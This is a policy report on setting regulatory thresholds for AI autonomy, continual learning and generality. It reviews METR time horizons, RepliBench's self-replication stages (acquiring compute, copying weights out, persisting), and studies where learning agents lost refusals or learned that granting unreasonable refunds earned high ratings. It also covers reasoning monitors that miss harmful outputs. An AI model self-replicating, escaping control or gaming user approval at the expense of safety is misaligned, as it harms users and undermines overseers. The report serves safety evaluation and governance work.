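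Errors in the human times cause errors in the horizons. In the 228-task suite, METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of tasks and used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons to allow for such uncertainty. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an 8-hour horizon might really be 3.5 hours or 18. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

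At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress. That is tolerable for forecasting when models will reach a certain level, but it is a serious problem for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a legal limit. For example, nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 was above or below 24 hours.

A regulator could treat a model as over the limit unless its developer shows that the whole confidence interval is below it. Developers would then have a reason to pay for longer tasks and better human timings. But a harmless model could face restrictions only because nobody had built the tests to clear it.

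### Tidy tasks and real work

The most common objection to the time horizon is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. A programmer at a company deals with vague requests, undocumented old code, and colleagues who change their minds. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own ratings of how messy its tasks were. No model in that analysis succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which the article argues should have been the headline result.

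METR concedes much of this. It describes its tasks as "cleaner" than economically valuable work and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. The people METR times also have little background on the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. METR responds that it never meant the horizon to show how much of a job a model could take over. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons varied widely.

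Evidence from late 2026 supports the critics on the size of the gap. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gave six leading models tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design evaluations for its research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam analysed internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam put the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high.

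This is a good reason not to leave an agent alone for a week just because it has a one-week horizon, but a weaker reason to ignore the horizon as a warning of danger. Some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, are tidy in METR's sense because the attempt either works or doesn't, and the agent can tell which. METR's tests may be more realistic for these tasks than for office work.

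### Tests of research and self-replication

Other evaluations measure parts of autonomous capability that a single horizon leaves out. METR released RE-Bench in 2024 to test research engineering, the practical work of building and improving AI models. It has seven open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip, and scores each solution on quality rather than as pass or fail. For comparison, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts.

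On RE-Bench, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents ran on 2024 models, so their scores are badly out of date. METR has since used RE-Bench problems in its time-horizon suite. The design is still useful for setting a limit because it tests whether an agent keeps improving when it has more time.

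RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, tests the component skills of self-replication. To spread without permission, a model would have to obtain money and computing power, copy its own weights out of the developer's systems, install them on other machines and keep running there. RepliBench covers these stages with 20 families of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of these families. When AISI used the hardest version of each family, that number fell to nine. Models struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

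AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. The models of late 2026 have much longer time horizons, so they would probably score higher.

Scores on separate skills can exaggerate the danger that a model could carry out a whole task. If self-replication took five steps and a model had an independent 80% chance at each, it would complete all five about a third of the time. Its chances would be better if it could retry failed steps or get help from a person. A limit based on RepliBench would at least be tied to a specific harm, whereas a long time horizon might only mean that a model is good at writing business software.

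### How much autonomy users allow

Anthropic's study of Claude Code measured permitted autonomy by the length of a turn, the time between the agent starting work and stopping. The agent may stop because it has finished, because it has a question, or because the user has interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that this measure is imperfect. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, and so does an agent that divides the work among several copies of itself. Both changes make the agent look less autonomous, even though it may be doing more without supervision.

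Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't measure whether users were watching during the turns they didn't interrupt.

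Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. So counting an agent's stops would not measure how often a person has a chance to prevent harm.

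Anthropic examined nearly a million actions taken outside Claude Code by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work afterwards.

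Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer, rather than by a count of minutes or interruptions. A collaborator shares the planning and work with the agent, and either can take over. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge or preferences. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck or needs consent for an action. An observer can only watch and use an emergency stop.

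"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which a given agent may operate in a given setting. It also proposes testing an agent by finding the least user involvement it needs to reach a required accuracy. This connects permitted autonomy to evidence of capability, which neither the time horizon nor the Claude Code data does alone. But the role on the certificate may differ from what the user actually does. The operator of Uber's test car was supposed to monitor the road but wasn't watching it before the crash. Similarly, someone who clicks "approve" without reading is an approver on paper but supervises less than an attentive observer.

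### Three places for a limit

A rule could limit what a model can do, what a particular deployment allows it to do, or how long it runs before someone checks.

A developer can test a model against a capability limit once, before release, and apply the result to every customer. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, formerly had a checkpoint for models that could do two to eight hours of software work. But such a limit doesn't depend on how people use the model, so it would burden a company that has an agent summarise its own documents as much as one that lets an agent move money. It would also not cover simple programs such as Knight Capital's order router.

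A limit on the deployment can follow the possible damage more closely, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent changes medical records or makes a large payment. In Anthropic's data, Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and the two ratings often diverged. A rule aimed at autonomy alone would restrict sending meeting reminders (7.6 for autonomy, 1.7 for risk) before it restricted moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories (2.9 for autonomy, 4.8 for risk).

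A deployment limit works only if the deployer applies it. A criminal can ignore it, and a tired employee can approve actions without checking them. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, and its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later report from Anthropic, so it is easy to see why they might switch the prompts off. A rule that covered only customers would also have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, which began during OpenAI's own tests.

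Limiting the time between checks is simpler, because software can time an agent and stop it automatically. A check every hour might well have caught the test runs, lasting 10 to 34 hours, in which Claude broke into real systems. The limit has to be based on the agent's running time rather than the time a person would need for the same work, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

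Even running time is a poor guide for very fast systems. At Knight's rate of about 1,500 trades a second, a check every minute would have allowed 90,000 trades between checks. A cap on the number of actions, or on the money at stake, would have worked better. A time limit that restarts with each new agent would also miss work that continues from one agent to the next, as when OpenAI's agents passed on their discoveries through shared notes. The limit would need to cover the whole chain of work, including any copies running at the same time.

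Of the three, a capability limit seems most useful for deciding which models need extra controls, because it can apply before anyone is exposed to them. Deployment limits are better for choosing the controls, since they can be stricter for making a payment than for sending a meeting reminder. A cap on unchecked work is the best fallback if the other two fail, provided that someone competent does the checking and has the power to stop the agent.

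## What happens to a safety assessment when a deployed system keeps learning?

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it, so the test results hold until the next version.

If a deployed system learns from its users, its safety assessment starts to go out of date as soon as people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical programming assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. Before release, it had little knowledge of how to exploit software flaws and refused to write malware. Then security researchers discuss flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, often with good cause, and it learns to give in because that pleases them. After six months, its original test results are no longer accurate, though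 nobody has attacked it.

### Three levels of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues treat three kinds of continual learning as separate levels: in-context learning, storage-based learning (which uses saved notes or procedures) and parameter-based learning (which changes the weights). A system can combine all three.

In-context and storage-based learning are already widely used. Every chatbot that takes account of earlier messages learns in context, and agents such as Codex and Claude Cowork save memories and reusable skills. Parameter-based learning in general-purpose models was still mostly a research topic when Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote in May 2026.

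Some narrower systems do update their weights while in use. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. It learns from which suggestions programmers accept, and its makers update it every 1.5 to 2 hours. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that uses each day's trips to learn how to match drivers with riders.

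A rule should probably treat a system updated as often as Cursor Tab as one that learns continuously, even though calling each update a new version would put it outside the definition of adaptivity used here. METR's time-horizon tests take at least a week, and Cursor could release more than 80 further versions before the results came in.

Lessons stored in a model's weights are harder to undo than lessons saved as notes. An operator can delete a harmful note, but the Oxford Martin initiative points out that nobody can reliably remove one harmful lesson from the weights. Restoring an older copy of the model would also discard everything useful it had learned since. New learning can overwrite refusal training, which is stored in the same weights. These are good reasons to closely monitor learning that changes the weights, but experiments show that stored memory alone can greatly change how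 safely an agent behaves.

### Agents that became less safe as they learned

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe while learning to do ordinary work better in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. The agents could change by retraining their own model, adding to their memory, building tools, or revising their workflow (the sequence of steps they follow).

The clearest result for memory came from SE-Agent, a programming agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and saved summaries of the strategies that had worked, while its weights stayed the same. When the researchers then asked it for harmful code with those summaries in its context, it refused 54.4% of the time, down from 99.4%.

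For workflows, a program called AFlow searched for a sequence of steps that would do better on coding problems. It settled on writing three answers and choosing among them. The choosing step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which may be the most complete piece of malware when the request is malicious, even though the workflow itself looks harmless.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that each agent refused and the share it carried out successfully. The last column shows the results after the researchers added a safety instruction to the prompt, such as telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules.

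| Agent | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent (memory) | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent (memory) | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow (workflow) | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow (workflow) | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Safety declined more gradually with retraining. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues tested two such models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and found that the models' answers to harmful requests became steadily less safe. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

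A simulated customer-service agent changed much more abruptly. It dealt with customers for 100 rounds, saving its experiences, and the researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady through round 50, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, after round 50 the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Ten queries are too few to measure the drop precisely, but a tester who examined the agent at round 50 would have passed it.

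In a related test, the researchers gave leading models invented histories in which a certain action had always earned good feedback. In over 60% of cases, the models repeated the action even though it was against the interests of the user or the business. One told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the histories, the models never did this. But the researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often real experience would have this effect.

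The tool experiments are weaker evidence about learning. Agents that had built a tool for one task and then faced a similar but riskier one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but an agent that wrote new code each time might have made many of the same mistakes. The agents also accepted at least 92% of software packages containing hidden malicious code, but a frozen model can fail to spot malicious code too.

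### Later experiments

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) ran agents in pairs on ordinary assistant work, such as arranging medical appointments. One agent in each pair could update its instructions, memory or tools, while the other could not. The researchers then switched learning off and gave both the same safety tests. They used pairs because, they argue, agents also vary by chance, so comparing an agent's average safety before and after learning doesn't show that learning caused any particular failure.

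The agents that had learned failed 316 of 720 tests, and their partners failed none. An automated search exaggerated this contrast by looking for tests that the learning agent would fail and its partner would pass. A fairer comparison is the failure rate across all 3,435 attempts made during the search, which was 32% for the learning agents and 24% for their partners. But a search for failures still can't measure how often they happen in normal use. Learning also raised the share of the 720 tasks that agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2%.

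Other studies suggest how harmless experience can have bad effects. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), memory of users who wanted emotional support raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred a user's weaker poem from 21% to 55%. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes agents that succeed at a task by unsafe means and save the method as a reusable skill. According to *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), part of the problem is that stored experience consists of steps to carry out, which can override an agent's caution in a sensitive situation.

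Shao and colleagues' basic finding therefore seems sound, at least for agents with memory. The size of the effect is much less certain, because most of these tests focus on situations where the researchers expected problems.

### Testing a system over time

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study a system's trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes with experience. The evaluators would let the system work and learn for a long time in a sandbox, a closed environment with simulated users. At intervals they would pause its learning while they measure its capabilities and tendencies, because a system that learns during a test might learn to pass it. They would repeat the process with different simulated users, some of them malicious, to see what the system could become. They could also use the results to train a program that forecasts how a copy already in use will change.

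*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) carried out the measuring part of this plan. It first showed why counting violations over time can mislead. An agent handling the email of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, committed more violations as the months passed, but so did an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

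To separate the two effects, the researchers built up an agent's memory from simulated office work, locked it after every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 test requests each time. They counted a violation only if the agent misbehaved with its memory but not without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to the memory. For example, a medical assistant used one patient's records when answering another. The violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for memory systems that searched their whole history, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that used only recent events. The researchers had chosen requests likely to cause trouble, so the upward trend is more informative than the percentages.

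There is some evidence that evaluators could forecast average capability. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the company ByteDance, had five models learn from practice on 134 tasks for 12 hours. Each model's average score at time *t* closely followed the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

Here *S*max is the score the model approaches in the long run, *t*mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how sharply the score rises around that time. Claude Opus 4.8 had an *S*max of 55% and a *t*mid of 0.8 hours, so it reached half its eventual score in 48 minutes.

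Safety is likely to be harder to forecast, because a few badly behaved copies can matter more than the average. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that agents' average performance can improve while a few agents get much worse.

### Why forecasts may fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles to forecasting, both borrowed from the study of physical systems such as the weather. One is that small differences may grow exponentially. Suppose two copies of an assistant start out almost identical and the difference between them doubles every ten conversations. After 100 conversations, the difference will be about 1,000 times as large. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would therefore extend the useful forecast by only about 100 conversations.

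The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors, and tests may find only some of them. The customer-service agent may have been heading for one, since each new refund could earn another high rating and strengthen the habit. If 5% of possible histories led to a dangerous end state, an evaluator who simulated 20 histories would miss it 36% of the time, and one who simulated 100 would miss it less than 1% of the time. But these figures assume that simulated users behave like real ones. More runs won't reveal an end state that the system reaches only with a kind of user nobody thought to simulate.

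Nobody knows how common either problem is. A single example would prove that a system has one of them, but ruling them out is much harder. Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of the interactions and found that violations usually still rose with experience. This is mildly reassuring about memory-based agents because it suggests that small differences in history don't completely change their behavior, but it isn't evidence about systems that update their weights.

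Developers could also make systems easier to forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that bring similar copies closer together over time, checks that each change must pass before it takes effect, and automatic switches that pause or reverse learning. However, checks can also block useful changes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, safeguards blocked 16.5% of improvements while halving the share of harmful updates that got through, from 12.4% to 6.2%. The checks agreed with later results only about 56% of the time, so the safeguards made the system accept fewer updates without making it better at distinguishing improvements from harmful updates.

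Monitoring a deployed system's output seems useful as a supplement to repeated testing, but it wouldn't replace it. Das and colleagues tried a version of this by monitoring the written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst on agents that had built faulty tools, because the fault was in the tool's code and the reasoning could look harmless.

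### How much do current systems learn?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much experience improves an AI system's work. It has six tasks, each a series of related problems. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. An agent that remembers what the labels mean can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the labels change, so the agent must also notice that some of what it learned is out of date.

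A strong model might do well without learning anything, so the researchers run each system twice, once with its experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. They then calculate its gain:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could still gain, or 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it simply kept the full record of its earlier work in its context. Systems with special memory software mostly did worse, and one of the most elaborate, ACE, had a gain of only 8.6% with GPT-5.4.

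These models are no longer the strongest. In late November 2026, the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only the original twelve systems. But Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Routed Continual Learning*, tested newer models at Meta on the same six tasks, mixed with problems from banking customer service. The table shows average scores out of a maximum of 1.

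| Model | No memory | One shared history | Experience sorted by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.401 |

In the last column, another model sorted the agents' experience into separate groups and chose a type of memory for each. This more than doubled the scores without changing the weights of the agents' models. A developer who measured adaptivity at release with a poor memory system could therefore badly underestimate how much the same model would learn with a better one.

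*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer professional assignments, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of assignments. These scores reflect both learning and skills the model already had, so they are less useful for setting an adaptivity threshold than a measure of improvement.

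Systems can also lose what they have learned, even when their weights stay fixed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a small model. One method, which only rewrites the model's instructions, improved performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the model moved on to biology.

Low scores on these benchmarks offer little reassurance about safety, because the benchmarks measure how well a system learns to do useful work, and a system that learns this slowly can still pick up unsafe behavior quickly. SE-Agent lost almost half of its refusals after only three rounds of experience.

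### The case for letting systems learn

Behdin and colleagues argue that many systems should never stop learning, namely those that operate in a world too complex to prepare for fully and that receive a reliable signal of how well they are doing. The world can change because of what the system itself does, as when Lyft sends a driver across town and leaves fewer drivers behind. It can also change for outside reasons, and users or regulators may want something new from the system. A system that stays the same then gets worse at its job.

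Regulators can't assume that a system will stay safe just because it doesn't keep learning. An industrial robot may pass every test when new, but as its joints wear, the same commands produce different movements. If the robot can measure and correct its errors, learning protects the people around it.

However, most of Behdin and colleagues' evidence from deployed systems concerns performance. Programmers accepted Cursor Tab's suggestions 28% more often once it learned from their choices, and Lyft's system earned over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Such signals can be misleading about safety. A programmer may accept code without noticing a security flaw, and the customer-service agent went wrong because a customer gave it a high rating.

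Learning therefore seems most likely to improve safety when the system learns from a signal that directly measures the harm to be avoided, as with the robot's errors. The case is much weaker for a general assistant that learns from users' approval. Developers could get some of the benefit by retraining a system regularly and testing each version before release. Behdin and colleagues object that this lets the system deteriorate until someone decides to retrain it. They also recommend a ready fallback version and continuous safety monitoring, which suggests that even strong supporters of learning should want repeated tests.

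### What an adaptivity threshold could count

The simplest threshold would depend on the level of learning. A regulator can usually tell from a system's design, before release, whether it stores memories or updates its weights. But the level is a poor guide to danger, because SE-Agent became much more likely to write harmful code through memory alone. Cursor Tab updates its weights but only suggests edits.

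A threshold could instead depend on how much a system's behaviour has changed since its last test. The Oxford Martin initiative calls such limits drift bounds. Evaluators would give the same questions to the original system and the current one, with learning paused, and require a full assessment if, say, refusals of harmful requests had fallen by more than five percentage points. This comes closest to what matters, but if an assistant learns separately from each of a million users, evaluators could examine only a sample of the million versions.

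An average could also hide serious failures. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, addresses this by comparing each update with the starting version, counting the cases that got worse and reporting the worst stage. The test procedure can also affect the result. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on simulated data and found that how much the networks appeared to forget depended on how the researchers divided and ordered the same material. A rule would need to fix these choices in advance, or a developer could pick the ones that made its system look most stable.

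Time since the last test is easier to check. An assessment could expire after six months, which would also cover frozen systems that have become outdated. For a system that learns, though, the number of interactions is probably a better measure than the number of days. A busy help desk might handle 60 conversations in an hour, while one household might take months to have that many.

Rules could combine these measures by using the level of learning to decide which systems need repeated tests and the number of interactions to decide when to test them. After a large change in behaviour, the developer would have to pause learning and reassess the system. The count of interactions, like a time limit on unchecked work, should cover every agent that contributes to a shared memory.

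## How is generality measured, and does breadth add risk of its own?

The obvious measure of generality, the number of tasks a system can do, depends on how those tasks are divided. Suppose one program translates between any two of 20 languages, while another drafts letters, books travel and checks invoices. If translation counts as one task, the second program is three times as general, but if each direction between two languages counts separately, the first can do 380 tasks and the second only three.

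Grading by level reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a program that handles both tax law and contract law could get either G.2 or G.3, depending on whether the two count as related tasks or as different domains.

### Success against difficulty

*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) plots a system's success rate against the difficulty of its tasks. The area under the curve measures capability, or how far the system's skill reaches. The steepness of the curve measures generality, or how evenly the skill is spread. A steep drop indicates a general system because, if two systems have the same area under their curves, the one with the steeper drop fails fewer of the easier tasks.

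They illustrate this with agents that try to reach a goal on a grid. A grid's difficulty is the chance that an agent moving at random would fail. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. One that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is more specialised, because it fails on some easy grids.

The same contrast appears in an imaginary test of ten fields, each with one task at each of five difficulty levels. An all-rounder solves the easier tasks in every field, while a specialist solves every task in five fields and none in the other five.

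| Difficulty | Solved by the all-rounder | Solved by the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 5 (hardest) | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Total | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

Both systems average 50% and have a capability of 2.5 levels (1 + 1 + 0.5 for the all-rounder and 5 × 0.5 for the specialist). But the all-rounder is far more general, because its success rate falls from 100% to zero between levels 2 and 4, while the specialist's stays at 50% at every level. Only the specialist can do any of the hardest tasks, which matters a great deal if one of its fields is virology.

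One advantage of this method is that adding impossible tasks to the test lowers a system's average but leaves its capability unchanged. The mix of fields still matters. If someone split each of the specialist's fields in two, the specialist would solve ten of 15 tasks at every level and look more capable without having learned anything. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that a curve's steepness doesn't show whether the tasks come from very different areas. A chess program that solved every puzzle up to a certain difficulty would have a very steep curve. A regulator would therefore still need an agreed list of fields and a measure of difficulty that works in all of them.

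METR's time horizon has a similar structure, with task length as a proxy for difficulty. The horizon *h* describes how difficult a task a model can handle, and the steepness *b* describes how evenly its skill is spread, but only across the mostly technical tasks METR uses.

### Eighteen scales

Burden and Hernández-Orallo later helped apply these ideas to language models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover knowledge of different subjects, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. GPT-4o followed written descriptions of each level, and its ratings generally agreed well with those of a panel of five people.

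A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, leaving out questions that are more demanding on some other scale. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would have lowered its accuracy to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3.

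The resulting profile helps predict how a model will do on new tasks. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question requires 4. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to make such predictions for 15 models. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the program identified the one it got right about 84% of the time, and 75% of the time on benchmarks left out of its training. Guessing would give 50%. Such predictions are useful for judging a general system, since nobody can test it on everything it might do.

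Zhou and colleagues' method doesn't produce a single score for generality. A regulator could count the scales on which a model reaches, say, level 4, but some of the scales overlap. Questions that require a lot of abstraction usually require a lot of logical reasoning, so the count would partly measure the same skill twice. All the questions were text, and few tested what agents do.

### The AGI score

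*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a single score for generality. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on a standard theory of human intelligence, it divides AGI into ten parts worth 10% each and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people.

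| Part | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

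Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which an evaluator might test by asking a model to summarise the ending of a story it read the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so current models have no official score. Many agents now keep notes between sessions, which would help with such a test. But Hendrycks and colleagues might not give these agents full marks, because they regard long contexts and search tools as workarounds that can hide a lack of real memory.

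Because this part of the AGI score measures adaptivity, a rule with separate thresholds for adaptivity and generality would count adaptivity twice if it used the score to measure generality.

The equal weights are also debatable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that they let speed make up for a total lack of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited because it remembers nothing, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

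Another option is to combine the parts in a way that penalises gaps. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain and compares models under different values of an exponent *p*. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the scores on the ten parts, each as a fraction of its maximum, a generalised mean combines them as

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

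With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With *p* = ½, it gets 49%. As *p* approaches zero, so does GPT-5's score, because one of its component scores is zero. A legal threshold of 50% would therefore cover or exempt GPT-5 depending on the value chosen for *p*, even though the model is the same.

People have started to claim that AGI exists. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) responds that Huang gave no definition or test, and that no test is generally accepted. A rule that took effect when a model became "AGI" would probably lead to the same argument in court.

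### Weak spots in broad systems

A system can be competent at a wide range of tasks and still fail at some very easy ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people could answer without special knowledge. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, made up of an original and three close variants.

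The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. All five scored 100% when one success in four was enough, so they had the necessary skills but didn't use them reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

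Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

These percentages don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once, and they favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. Still, the gap between 97% and 86% means a generality threshold has to specify how consistent a model must be, just as a time-horizon threshold has to specify a success rate.

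A gap in a model's skills makes it safer only if the harm in question requires the missing skill. A model that can't count coffee mugs may still be able to help someone write malware. A rule that applied only once a model was competent at everything could therefore take effect far too late.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Because generality is hard to measure, regulators often use training compute instead, as the EU does. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so it can estimate compute before training, but it can't test generality until the model is finished.

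Compute is also related to breadth. Bigger models trained on more text are usually better at many things, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found a strong correlation between training compute and a variety of capabilities. But a compute threshold can still misclassify individual models.

Efficient small models are one source of error. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a model with 32 billion parameters answered 74.8% of questions correctly, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, answered 68.3%. The smaller model was distilled, which means it was trained on the output of a stronger one. Its own training run can therefore use little compute, because the compute-intensive learning happened when the stronger model was trained. It had also learned to reason step by step, which takes more computation per answer.

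The largest models did best on the knowledge scales, while small reasoning models did well on logic and on understanding other people's minds. This comparison is by size, but training compute usually rises with size, so the results suggest that compute is a better guide to how much a model knows than to how well it reasons.

Training compute also doesn't account for how a model is used. In Goemans and colleagues' example, Qwen3-4B matched larger models by spending more computation on each answer. The surrounding software can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, though its training compute was the same both times.

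A compute threshold could also class a narrow model as general. A model trained only on protein sequences would still have only one kind of skill, even if the developer used an enormous amount of computation. Compute therefore seems useful for deciding which models to test for generality but unsuitable as the final measure.

### Does breadth make a system more dangerous?

A broad system might carry out all the steps of a harmful project. Someone planning a biological attack could need help with virology, laboratory work, buying supplies and raising money. If they had to recruit four specialists, any of the four might refuse and call the police. If each had an independent 25% chance of doing so, the plan would get through recruitment only 32% of the time. A single AI system with all four skills would remove this obstacle, unless it also refused.

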